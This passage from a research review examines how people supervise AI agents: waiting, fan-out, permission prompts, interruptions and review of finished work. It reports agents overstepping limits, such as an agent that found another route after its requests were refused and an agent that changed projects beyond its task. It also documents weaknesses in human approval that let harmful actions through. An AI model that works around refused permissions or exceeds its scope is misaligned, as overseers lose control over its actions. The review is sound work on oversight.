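Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a second chat that sits beside the agent's own chat in the same browser tab. It can read the conversation, the log and the unfinished work but cannot change them. Users can ask it questions or use it to draft their next instruction. Sidecar also lists ideas to explore and choices the agent made that the user did not specify. In the researchers' invented example, a product manager asks an agent for a web page for organising a shared meal, and Sidecar lists the agent's choice of a formula for how many dishes to prepare.

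The suggestions appear in small text that users can ignore, as the people interviewed had wanted. One expected to react to anything more prominent with "don't tell me what to do".

Sixteen employees of a large technology company, all regular users of agents, tested Sidecar. Eight made short promotional videos with an AI tool, and the other eight had an agent build small web tools. Each did one task with Sidecar and a similar one without it, spending about 15 minutes on each, and the researchers varied the order. They asked participants to wait as they normally would, including by doing other things. The median wait was 76 seconds without Sidecar and 72 seconds with it.

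Participants spent 35% of their waiting time in other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. They left the agent's tab during 26 of 56 waits without Sidecar and 7 of 63 with it. These figures don't include some distractions, such as when a participant kept the agent's tab open but picked up a phone.

Participants also rated both conditions on a seven-point scale. The median rating for attention drifting from the task fell from 6 to 3 with Sidecar, and the rating for making progress during the wait rose from 2 to 5. People also reported feeling more involved in what the AI was doing and considering more alternatives. However, the rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5. Ratings for effort and time pressure rose too, but these two differences were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 11 questions.

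Some of the extra load came from working out how a suggestion related to what the agent was doing. One participant was comfortable thinking one step ahead, but new suggestions arrived while they were still following up the last one, leaving them in a "loop" of thinking ahead. A designer was shown details of an algorithm she had deliberately left to the agent. The researchers think the short session and unfamiliar interface may also have added to the workload.

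It is less clear whether Sidecar improved supervision. Six participants discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One saw what kind of browser game the agent was building, realised they wanted something else and stepped in. But ratings for understanding the AI's actions and noticing choices nobody had asked for rose only slightly, and the differences could be due to chance. Many participants also paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main chat.

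The researchers did not measure whether Sidecar led to better work or saved time overall. One participant who is normally "doing five other things" during a wait said that with Sidecar they were "on it the whole time". This is an improvement if Sidecar replaces distractions such as the shopping and lunch menus some participants looked at during the experiment, but a loss if it replaces useful work. With a side chat, the clerk would spend the free 25 minutes on invoices again, so the chat would need to improve the matches or next month's instructions enough to justify that time.

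Participants repeatedly said they wanted to know how long a wait would last. The researchers tried using a language model to predict this from the start of a run, but the predictions were not accurate enough and tended to overestimate the wait. A good estimate might help the clerk more than a side chat, since someone who knows a run will take 25 minutes can plan other work.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

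Another way to use the time is to start a second agent. Researchers who studied mobile robots in the early 2000s developed an estimate of how many one person could handle. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called this number the fan-out. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person stops attending to it, and on interaction effort, which is roughly the time the person must spend on the robot before leaving it again:

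fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction effort + 1

The added one stands for the robot that the person is dealing with while the others run.

In the invoice example, the neglect time is the 25-minute run. Briefing, checking and average repairs take 21 minutes. The fan-out is 25 ÷ 21 + 1, or about 2.2, so the clerk could keep two agents busy. Counting only the 5-minute briefing as interaction would give 25 ÷ 5 + 1, or six agents. Even a genuine demonstration of one person starting six agents at once is therefore weak evidence of how many that person could supervise. If the clerk watches the agent throughout, the neglect time is zero and the fan-out is one, as it is for someone driving a car.

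An agent can have a higher fan-out without getting more work done. The slower agent has a fan-out of about 3.1 because the clerk can leave it alone for its 45-minute run. Olsen and Goodrich noted that designers could likewise increase a robot's neglect time just by slowing it down. Each batch of invoices still needs 21 minutes of the clerk's attention, so the clerk can finish fewer than three batches an hour, however many agents are running. Only reducing the time spent on briefing, checking or repair would raise that limit. Olsen and Goodrich similarly advised designers to focus on reducing interaction effort if they wanted people to control more robots.

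Olsen and Wood tested the idea in *Fan-out* (2004) with simulated robots that searched a maze. In one test, eight people competed for cash prizes, each with 18 robots available. On average, they kept 1.5 robots active when the robots stopped at obstacles, 2.9 when the robots could bounce off them and 5.1 when the robots could plan a route. As predicted, people could use more robots at once when the robots ran longer on their own, while the calculated effort per interaction stayed about the same.

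The first method of measuring neglect time left the user out and gave figures that were too high. In practice, people redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, gave it only short tasks when they did not trust it, and watched robots that were working well. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to measuring how long a robot stayed active after a command, whether or not anyone was watching, and divided that by interaction time. Even then, the estimate was least reliable when the fan-out was close to one. The clerk's figure of 2.2 agents may be too high for the same reasons, since a nervous clerk will not leave an agent alone for 25 minutes just because it can run that long.

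The simple formula also treats interaction effort as fixed, but it grows as people add robots. The person has to decide which robot needs attention and then remember what it was doing. Olsen and Goodrich thought that regaining this context was probably the largest limit on fan-out, regardless of what the robots could do. A clerk with one agent on invoices and another on expense claims has to recall a different set of rules at every switch between them. If this adds 3 minutes per batch, the fan-out drops from 2.2 to about 2.0.

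Agents may also need the same person at the same time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes two coding agents that have both paused with questions. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day in a sales report. The person can answer only one agent at a time, so the other waits, even if the person has enough time for both on average. An agent can reduce the delay by asking early and continuing with other parts of its task. But if it asks something it could have found out itself, it may hold up a question that only the person can answer.

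A more basic problem is knowing when the neglect time has ended. The simplest robots in these studies stopped when they hit an obstacle, so the operator could see they needed help. An agent that has adopted a wrong matching rule keeps filling in rows, so its mistake is harder to see. Olsen and Goodrich noted a similar problem with robots that move quickly towards a target but are heading into a dead end. A neglect time of 25 minutes assumes that the clerk can leave any mistake until the run is over, which is reasonable when the agent is drafting a spreadsheet but not when it is sending payments.

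Better tools may help people supervise more agents. In a test of *ParallelPilot* (2026), a tool for monitoring several coding agents, participants completed more work in less time with it and expected to be able to supervise 1.44 more agents comfortably. That figure is a prediction, mostly by people with little experience of running agents in parallel. A second agent is useful only if there is a second job for it, and a clerk with one batch of invoices a month may not have one.

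### Measured times

Wang and colleagues hired 48 freelancers to do 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, with three people per task, and recorded what they did on their computers. They then gave the same tasks to four agent set-ups. On tasks that both a person and an agent completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time.

At that rate, the agent would do the clerk's hour of matching in 7 minutes. A clerk who watched the whole run would still save 32 minutes, compared with 39 in the original unwatched case, so watching would matter much less. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', so checking and repairs would probably take more than the 16 minutes in the example.

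The freelancers could use any tools they liked, and about a quarter of their recorded workflows involved AI. Those who used it for single steps, such as getting design ideas, worked 24.3% faster than people who used no AI, while those who relied on it for whole tasks were 17.7% slower. The slower group spent their time reviewing and debugging the AI's output, which the researchers think often took longer than doing the task by hand.

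The 17.7% figure is based on very few cases. About 12 of the 48 workflows involved AI, and three quarters of those used it for single steps, which leaves about three in which freelancers handed over the whole task. The freelancers also chose their own methods. Wang and colleagues suggest that people with less expertise were more likely to delegate everything, and they might have been slower anyway.

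A slowdown of that size would stretch the 60-minute invoice task to about 71 minutes. With a 5-minute briefing and a 7-minute run, the clerk would have to spend 59 minutes on checking and repairs, nearly as long as matching the invoices from scratch. When an agent is this fast, a bad spreadsheet can therefore use up much more of the time saved than watching the agent can.

The time spent on manual work also includes some checking. Wang and colleagues observed that people who build something directly on screen check it as they go, whereas work produced by a program needs a separate check. The clerk who matches invoices by hand sees every amount while typing it in. Newer agents should make fewer mistakes than those in the study, which date from 2025 and in some cases used models as old as GPT-4o. But opening an invoice to confirm an amount takes the clerk the same time whichever agent entered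 it.

The faster results for single steps suggest that dividing a task may work better than handing all of it over. In one demonstration, an agent failed a data analysis task because it got stuck finding the files. When a person found them first, the agent produced a correct result and completed the analysis 68.7% faster than a person working alone. The clerk might similarly keep the five awkward invoices and delegate the other 35, but someone would first have to look at all 40 to identify them.

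## Does approving or interrupting an agent's steps catch its mistakes?

A supervisor can influence an agent's run without watching all of it, either by answering permission prompts as they appear or by letting the agent carry on and interrupting it when something looks wrong. Both take less time than constant watching, so they would be worth using if they caught the mistakes that matter.

### From approving to interrupting

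Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn took about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Most turns therefore involved only a short wait, and turns long enough for a lunch break were rare.

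Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when it needs redirecting. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and Claude Code required approval by default, so some of the change may just come from people adjusting the settings. The experienced users may also have been different from the start. The data covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025,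 so anyone with 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day.

The records also can't show whether people interrupted when something was going wrong. Suppose a supervisor starts 100 runs, 20 of which contain a serious mistake, and interrupts nine. The interruption rate is 9% regardless of which nine they were. If all nine contained a serious mistake, the supervisor stopped nearly half of the bad runs. If the interruptions had nothing to do with mistakes, only about two of the nine would have contained one.

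Many interruptions had little to do with errors. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, at 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and asked more directly why they step in. The most common reason, chosen by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. About half had stepped in because it was changing more than they had asked. Only 34% chose a risky or destructive command. People seem to interrupt mainly to keep the agent on the task, which they can do after a glance at its progress, but a dangerous command may take effect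 before anyone looks.

Independent data suggest that people correct agents much more often after a turn ends than during it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns but objected to the result of about 46%, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting a failure. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, so they often had little time to interrupt. Claude stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, much less often than in Anthropic's own data, so a supervisor can't count on the agent to stop and ask about a doubtful invoice.

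Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code records up to about April 2026. Jellyfish sells companies analytics software for measuring their engineering teams' work. The median session in the records lasted one minute, and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. Jellyfish classed supervision as low when the person was active for no more than 30% of a turn. Supervision was low in 9% of turns below the 90th percentile in length and in 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns.

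Much of this difference comes from Jellyfish's definitions, so it is weak evidence that people abandon the runs that most need attention. Jellyfish counts a turn as the stretch between one human input and the next, so a long turn almost has to contain little human activity. Someone reading the log without typing would probably count as absent. Some long runs also involved little work to supervise, such as one that lasted more than three hours because the agent was waiting for an automated software process to finish. Jellyfish says its data cannot distinguish a user who interrupts from one who adds information.

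### The planted command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which a research firm planted a mistake to measure how often people would catch it. The firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment built for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

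Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check stopped 89% of the same commands, and in August 2026 Anthropic made that check the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans.

In ordinary use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex, but a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that share of the requests were harmless. The experiment is better evidence because every tester should have refused the planted command.

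Testers' declining alertness over a session explains only a small part of the failure. About 83% of those who saw the command early, before they had much time to tire of prompts, still approved it. If everyone had stayed as alert as that group, the overall share who caught the command would have risen from 13.6% to only about 17%. Shorter sessions or more breaks might therefore help only a little.

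### Why people stop reading

Research on vigilance and habituation could explain the decline. In the experiments Bainbridge cited, vigilance failed after about half an hour. Habituation means that people respond less to something the more often they meet it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cites research in which repeated exposure to security warnings reduced people's attention to them.

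Habituation probably fits permission prompts better than a decline in vigilance does. A practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds". At that rate, 50 prompts would take a little over eight minutes, much less than the half-hour in the vigilance experiments. This is only a rough comparison, because Anthropic does not report how long its testers took. Answering prompts also requires regular action, whereas vigilance tasks mostly involve waiting. Bainbridge's plant operators, who wrote down readings without noticing them, are a closer parallel.

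People may also choose to stop reading. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* checked the AI's work at first, then decided it was doing a good job and became "mindless". Another knew they were being careless and called it a problem of discipline. But a third said that when they were really busy, they might not realise they had stopped thinking. A warning about carelessness might help the third participant, but the second already knew they were being careless.

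Clicking through requests can be reasonable when harmful ones are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and reading each request properly takes ten seconds. The supervisor would spend almost three hours reading for every harmful request they found. That is too long to spend preventing a misplaced file that takes ten minutes to restore, but worth it to prevent the deletion of a customer database. Supervisors have to decide how closely to read a request before they know which kind it is.

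Suppose the agent asks the invoice clerk to approve each of the 40 spreadsheet rows and then an email to a supplier, which is the only one of the 41 actions that the clerk cannot undo. By the time the email comes up, the clerk has learned to expect that the right answer is always yes and is used to approving without reading.

### Would people do better in their own work?

Anthropic published these results while changing its product, and a low score for human reviewers supported the change. It gives few details of the experiment, omitting the commands, the number of testers in the early and late groups, and how it chose when to plant each command. These omissions make the decline harder to interpret, because each tester faced only one planted command. If people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner, the late group may have contained more careless testers to begin with.

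The software developer Simon Willison wrote that confirmation fatigue is real in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's announcement. He found it entirely believable that constant approval requests do not keep people safe. This is an informed opinion rather than a replication of the experiment.

The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to read the prompts, and less idea of which commands belonged in the project, than someone whose own files were at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. It is unclear which effect was larger. The 13.6% figure is a good reason to doubt that approval prompts offer much protection, but not a reliable estimate of how often a developer would stop a dangerous command at work.

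In real use, many people avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Anthropic also used an AI model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which people approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This figure does not apply to ordinary sessions, because only flagged ones were graded, but it does show that harmful actions get through manual approval outside an experiment.

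People did much better in another experiment, which used plainer prompts and far more actions worth refusing. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were needed for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the tasks. They completed about 94% of the necessary actions, so they weren't just refusing everything.

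Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had asked it to, but many people might welcome the call, so not everything they approved was a mistake. They blocked about 68% of the other actions.

Several differences between the studies could explain the contrast with 13.6%. People may be more likely to read prompts when bad requests are common, and seven of Yan's 18 prompts deserved scrutiny, compared with one among perhaps dozens in Anthropic's test. Yan also described each action in everyday language, with the data, recipient or amount involved. The session took only about 11 minutes, and participants had just answered questions about which kinds of action they would allow.

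Yan's results give some reason to doubt that the proportion of bad requests explains the gap. A second group of 44 people saw only ten prompts each, because an AI model had already let eight of the necessary actions through. Seven of the ten prompts were for actions beyond the task, yet people blocked 53.9% of these, no more than the group with 18 prompts. Removing harmless requests might still matter over a working day with hundreds of prompts, which an 11-minute session cannot test.

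### Why do people reject plans more often than commands?

Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic suggests that people scrutinise plans more, but a plan also contains more to object to. If a supervisor objected to 3% of an agent's individual decisions, and the objections were independent, a plan with 16 decisions would have about a 39% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁶) of containing at least one they objected to. The number 16 was chosen to match the result, but the example shows that people could reject far more plans without reading any part of them more carefully.

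Plans are also easier to understand. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user very little information. Plans and previews of file changes give the most information.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, illustrates the problem with a request to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports it examined, the study classed 31 as involving approvals that gave the user too little information, and 80 as cases in which the user had let actions through automatically. The invoice clerk would be just as unable to tell what "run match.py" would do. But the clerk can judge a plan to match payments by amount and then by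 supplier name, because that is how they would do the job themselves.

Rejecting a plan is also easier than refusing a command in the middle of a run, because a refusal may leave the agent stuck and the supervisor working out what it should do instead. Some rejected plans may contain no mistake, because the user thought of something better after seeing the proposal. The 39% therefore shows that people engage with plans, but it doesn't measure how many errors they find in them.

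People may still approve a bad plan that looks good. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this in an experiment with 248 people, using an agent that planned and then carried out six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. By getting involved in the planning and the individual steps, participants could fix flawed plans and errors in carrying them out, but in some tasks they made the plan worse. Getting involved also took more mental effort and left them less confident in their decisions. It did not bring their trust into line with whether the outcome was right, and the researchers think plausible plans may have misled them. The agents were early ones and the tasks were simulated, but newer agents may well write plans that sound even more plausible.

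### What practitioners look for

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee was quite concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

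In the same survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, well above the 48% who said they read requests carefully. The 70% is also hard to reconcile with the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, though the experiment involved different people and tasks, and tested people's habits rather than asking about them. Volunteers who answer a survey about permissions may also care about them more than most people do.

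Few practitioners treated all requests alike. More than three quarters checked more closely when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain higher system privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Nearly everyone was more willing to let an agent read things than change them, and 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. These rules are a sensible way to save attention, but they depend on recognising the risky request, and a script with a harmless name would pass.

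Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not necessarily check its actions carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the finished code cannot make up for this, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

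Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents probably didn't make anyone careless, though, and other differences between the groups could explain the gap. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve several risky kinds of action without close review, perhaps because they had something concrete to examine. All of this is self-reported, and the sample was not representative of developers in general.

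Even after a supervisor refuses a request, an agent may find another way to do what they meant to forbid. One practitioner in Salerno and colleagues' interviews refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on another way. The practitioner could not tell whether the new method respected the limits they had tried to set. Denying a request blocks one action, but the supervisor may have meant to forbid the whole approach. Supervisors often do want the agent to find another way, for example if it can finish a task without opening a confidential file.

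An approval can be just as imprecise. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too, which its permissions allowed. Likewise, a clerk who lets an agent edit the invoice spreadsheet has allowed it to overwrite last month's figures, unless the software sets a narrower limit.

### Which steps are worth a prompt?

Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, studied people outside a programming environment, though again at a large technology company. Twenty employees gave instructions to what they believed was an agent booking holiday accommodation or shopping online. A researcher in another room controlled the mouse and keyboard so the team could stage specific problems. In one task the agent got stuck in a loop, and in another it chose the wrong option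 while appearing to work normally.

Many participants pressed the interrupt button, particularly when the agent was stuck or had made a mistake, and often then gave it a new instruction. But they were already paying attention, because the researchers had asked them to comment aloud as they followed the agent. Participants generally thought they would not watch this closely in real life, since the agent would then save them little time. One said the button was "definitely not enough" for someone who was not staring at the screen throughout. The study reports people's reactions rather than how many noticed each error, so it does not establish how well interrupting works, even for someone who is watching.

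Participants wanted the agent to ask before irreversible steps, such as a purchase they could not cancel or a call to a customer service representative. One was happy for it to log in and enter the payment details but wanted to be asked just before the final click. Others thought they would not worry much about small payments once the agent had proved reliable. Following these preferences would limit prompts to the steps that matter, so there would be fewer of them.

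Yan's third group comes closest to testing that idea. Before the simulated day, 35 participants set a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. They could allow it, forbid it or have the assistant ask each time, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Under these rules, they saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 59.6% in the group that decided on each action individually.

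Most of the actions beyond the task that went ahead had a person's approval. When a rule led the assistant to ask about such an action, participants approved it 67% of the time. Yan's study cannot show why. People who chose "forbid" never saw those prompts, so those who did may have been more permissive. Yan also recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, although the result was similar among the original participants. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment did not test this.

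Asking for approval works only if the person is prepared to refuse. Of the 35 participants, 23 chose "ask" as their rule for private information, and 17 of those 23 agreed when the assistant asked to read their private messages. None of the assigned tasks required private information, so a rule against reading it would not have hindered them, but participants did not know this when they set the rules. For the invoice clerk, a prompt showing the recipient, invoice and amount would be a reasonable safeguard if some emails to suppliers are necessary. If none are, the clerk would do better to deny the agent access to the email account.

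## How do people decide what to check in finished work?

When an agent finishes, its supervisor has to decide how much of the result to check. The finance clerk could open all 40 invoices, only the five awkward ones, or none. People mostly make this decision by habit, and the most detailed account of those habits comes from software developers.

### How developers review an agent's work

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. They divided oversight into setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring the run and reviewing the result. The developers talked most about review. They rarely monitored runs, perhaps because they had made the tasks so small that each run was short.

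How closely the developers reviewed code depended on what it was for. One read and approved every line, because colleagues working on the wider system would expect them to know exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype needed only for a demonstration. This is a sensible way to divide attention unless someone later turns the prototype into a product.

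Developers found an agent's code harder to review than their own. One who only wanted to change a font size spent quite a while working out how the code was organised. When developers asked an agent to fix one thing, they felt they had to review everything again because it might have changed other things too. The clerk has the same problem after asking the agent to fix row 12, although software that compares the two versions of the spreadsheet could show whether the other 39 rows have changed.

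### Rules of thumb

The developers used four rules of thumb to save effort. The interviews are good evidence that people use these rules, but Dhanorkar and colleagues did not measure how many errors the developers missed as a result.

The first is to check the plan instead of the work. One developer read the plan, objected to anything they disliked and didn't care what the agent did "in between". This works if the agent follows the plan and the plan covers every decision that matters. But other developers in the study had seen agents ignore instructions, or make an important technical decision and then contradict it hours later. The clerk's agent could follow its plan and still go wrong, because matching by amount, supplier and date may not show which of two identical invoices the company has paid.

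Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. A software test runs the code on a known case and compares the result with the expected one. Test results are much quicker to read than code, and one developer thought people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. The tests would then have to cover everything the software should do. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that tests capture only a narrow notion of correctness, and the programs that Sun and colleagues altered all passed their existing tests. If the agent writes the tests too, it may build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests. The clerk could test whether the spreadsheet's total equals the total paid. This would reveal a missing payment, but not two payments entered against each other's invoices.

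A third habit was eyeballing, which meant looking quickly over the output, the agent's reasons or its summary of changes. One developer scanned the function names in the code for any that seemed out of place. Eyeballing works for errors that look wrong. The clerk would notice an empty row or a payment of £1 million for stationery, but probably not a payment number from the previous month.

The riskiest rule was to trust the agent in unfamiliar areas. A developer who didn't know a code library said they usually had to trust the model. Another, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit". This is understandable, since the alternative may be to find an expert or give up the task, but it means people trust the agent most where they are least able to spot its mistakes. *Humans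 are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* cites a survey in which less experienced developers reported the largest productivity gains and the most trouble reviewing agents' code.

When work was unfamiliar, one participant gave two agents the same prompt and had more confidence in the answer if they agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence when the agents tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each agent is wrong 20% of the time about whether a payment settles an invoice. If their errors are independent, both will be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so about 6% of the answers they agree on will be wrong. If they always make the same errors, 20% of the agreed answers will be wrong, so the second agent adds nothing. Two agents reading the same blurred invoice or ambiguous instruction are probably somewhere in between. Disagreement is more useful because at least one agent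 must be wrong, so the clerk knows which payment to check.

### An error that looked like success

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched people with different levels of expertise use the same agent on the same task. The 20 participants, all employees of a large technology company, were data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers, five of each. They thought aloud as they worked and had 30 minutes to complete an assessment that a major US company had used to hire data scientists. Job applicants had been given several days to complete it without AI.

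The task was to build a model that uses data about how employees work to predict which of them will leave. Participants were told in the instructions that the data did not record who had left, so they had to find a reasonable substitute for that information.

Left to itself, the agent tended to solve this problem in a circular way. For example, it might count anyone who works long hours and rarely meets their manager as having left, then train a model to predict who had left from their working hours and meetings. The model would be right nearly every time because it was only reproducing the agent's own rule, but nobody could use it to learn who really leaves. Data scientists call this label leakage, because the information used to create the labels (the answers) is also given to the model that has to predict them. In this task, the agent's models typically had a reported accuracy of about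 90% or more. Such high accuracy should have been a warning of leakage here, even though it looks like success.

Fifteen participants submitted a notebook, a document combining code and results, containing a trained model. Eleven of the notebooks had label leakage, and none of the participants who submitted them noticed, including four whom Ma and colleagues classed as data science experts. The researchers had chosen the task knowing that the agent made this mistake, so 11 out of 15 is not a typical error rate for agents. The result is more informative about the participants, who missed the error even though the instructions mentioned the gap in the data.

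Some participants had tried to check the work. One asked the agent whether its work included everything the task required, and another had agents criticise each other's work, but both submitted complete notebooks without catching the leakage. A third kept reading the agent's output despite saying they "cannot really pick out issues". Reading more would probably not have helped someone who did not know what to look for.

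In a separate exercise, participants reviewed a flawed analysis without AI. About 70% noticed that it wrongly left out people who had not adopted the software being studied. Nobody noticed that the text explained what a negative correlation would mean even though the actual figure was −0.005, practically zero. The first mistake was visible in the description of the method, but finding the second required comparing the text with the numbers. A quick look at an agent's work is likely to miss this second kind of error too.

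### Finishing or understanding

Ma and colleagues also rated how much each person left to the agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the task but understood less of what they had made. The seven participants who could best explain their work, such as which data their model used, had notebooks that were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the 11 who understood less.

Experts more often than novices explored the data and broke the problem down before letting the agent build anything. Only two of the eight experts produced a fully working analysis with example results, compared with six of the 12 novices. One data scientist could explain everything about a notebook that was 12.5% complete. A designer, by contrast, typed two prompts and submitted a complete notebook but could not say how the model worked.

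According to the paper's abstract, people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. The notebooks of people with less understanding scored 51% for validity, compared with 62% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Expertise did not ensure careful inspection either. Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding, including one who handed the work to three more agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

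Participants had half an hour for work that normally takes days, which probably made it harder to both finish and inspect the work than it is in most jobs. The study included only 20 people from one company, so it is better evidence of how checking fails than of how often it fails. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved in the task than they had said they usually were, and none was more involved. The unfamiliar task may explain part of this, but people may also overestimate how closely they supervise when they describe their own habits.

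### Polished documents and approved systems

People may also skip a check because the work looks professional. *A-SAW* (Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider, 2026) tested an agent that drafts software architecture documents, which describe the parts of a system and how they connect. Thirteen architects and engineers at a large industrial company spent about 30 minutes generating and reviewing a draft, then gave interviews. One warned that because the documents look so polished, "sometimes people try to avoid the review".

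This was only one person's warning, but the researchers' measurements illustrate the problem. An AI model gave the agent's documents an average score of 89%, compared with 58% for documents that people had written before the company introduced the new tools. The score covered qualities such as completeness and consistency, but did not measure whether the design was right. A reader who judged the documents by how complete they looked could also miss errors in the design.

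Most participants did not think it was enough for a document to look good, and 11 of the 13 opposed using agents' documents that nobody had reviewed. Nine found or suspected at least one error in their drafts, and one draft described the wrong component. The four who found nothing all lacked both knowledge of the feature and time for review. But nine participants accepted their draft largely as it was, so at least five did so despite finding or suspecting an error. Several blamed the time limit. One estimated that reading, understanding and correcting such a document would take at least a day, although the agent had produced the draft in minutes.

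Klatt and colleagues recommend checking mainly the parts where the agent had to infer something. Four participants said they trusted the agent most when it drew on existing records and least when it had to fill gaps between undocumented systems. The clerk could start with the bank fee and the payment that covers two invoices, and leave the 35 exact matches for later. This works only if the clerk can tell which rows the agent had to guess.

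An official source can have a similar effect to a polished appearance. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues, 2026) studied a human resources search tool at a technology company with more than 300,000 employees. The tool answers employees' questions from company documents and links to its sources. It is not an agent, but its users also have to decide whether to check its answers. Of the 25 employees surveyed, 13 never or rarely clicked on the sources.

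Ali and colleagues conclude that some employees accepted answers because they came from an approved system, but their evidence is little more than one interviewee's view that people "innately trust things internally" at the company. People may also not have opened the sources because the question was minor or the answer was good enough. Another interviewee said they would not sell their house based on an AI answer, and described consulting managers, colleagues and family before making an important decision.

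Company approval may mean a system is secure and has access to the right documents, but its answers can still be wrong. This company told users that they relied on the AI at their own risk. Even clicking on the source would only confirm that the answer matched the HR article, which might be out of date. A clerk whose IT department has installed an invoice agent should ask what the department tested, since a security review would not have covered how well the agent matches payments.

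### Asking the agent to verify

Usage records suggest that people focus more on checking once an agent has done the work. In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) compared two products from the AI company Perplexity. Search answers questions in conversation, while Computer is an agent that carries out tasks. The researchers looked for users who had typed nearly identical first requests into both. Computer worked on its own for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search, and users' follow-up requests shifted towards verifying and extending the work.

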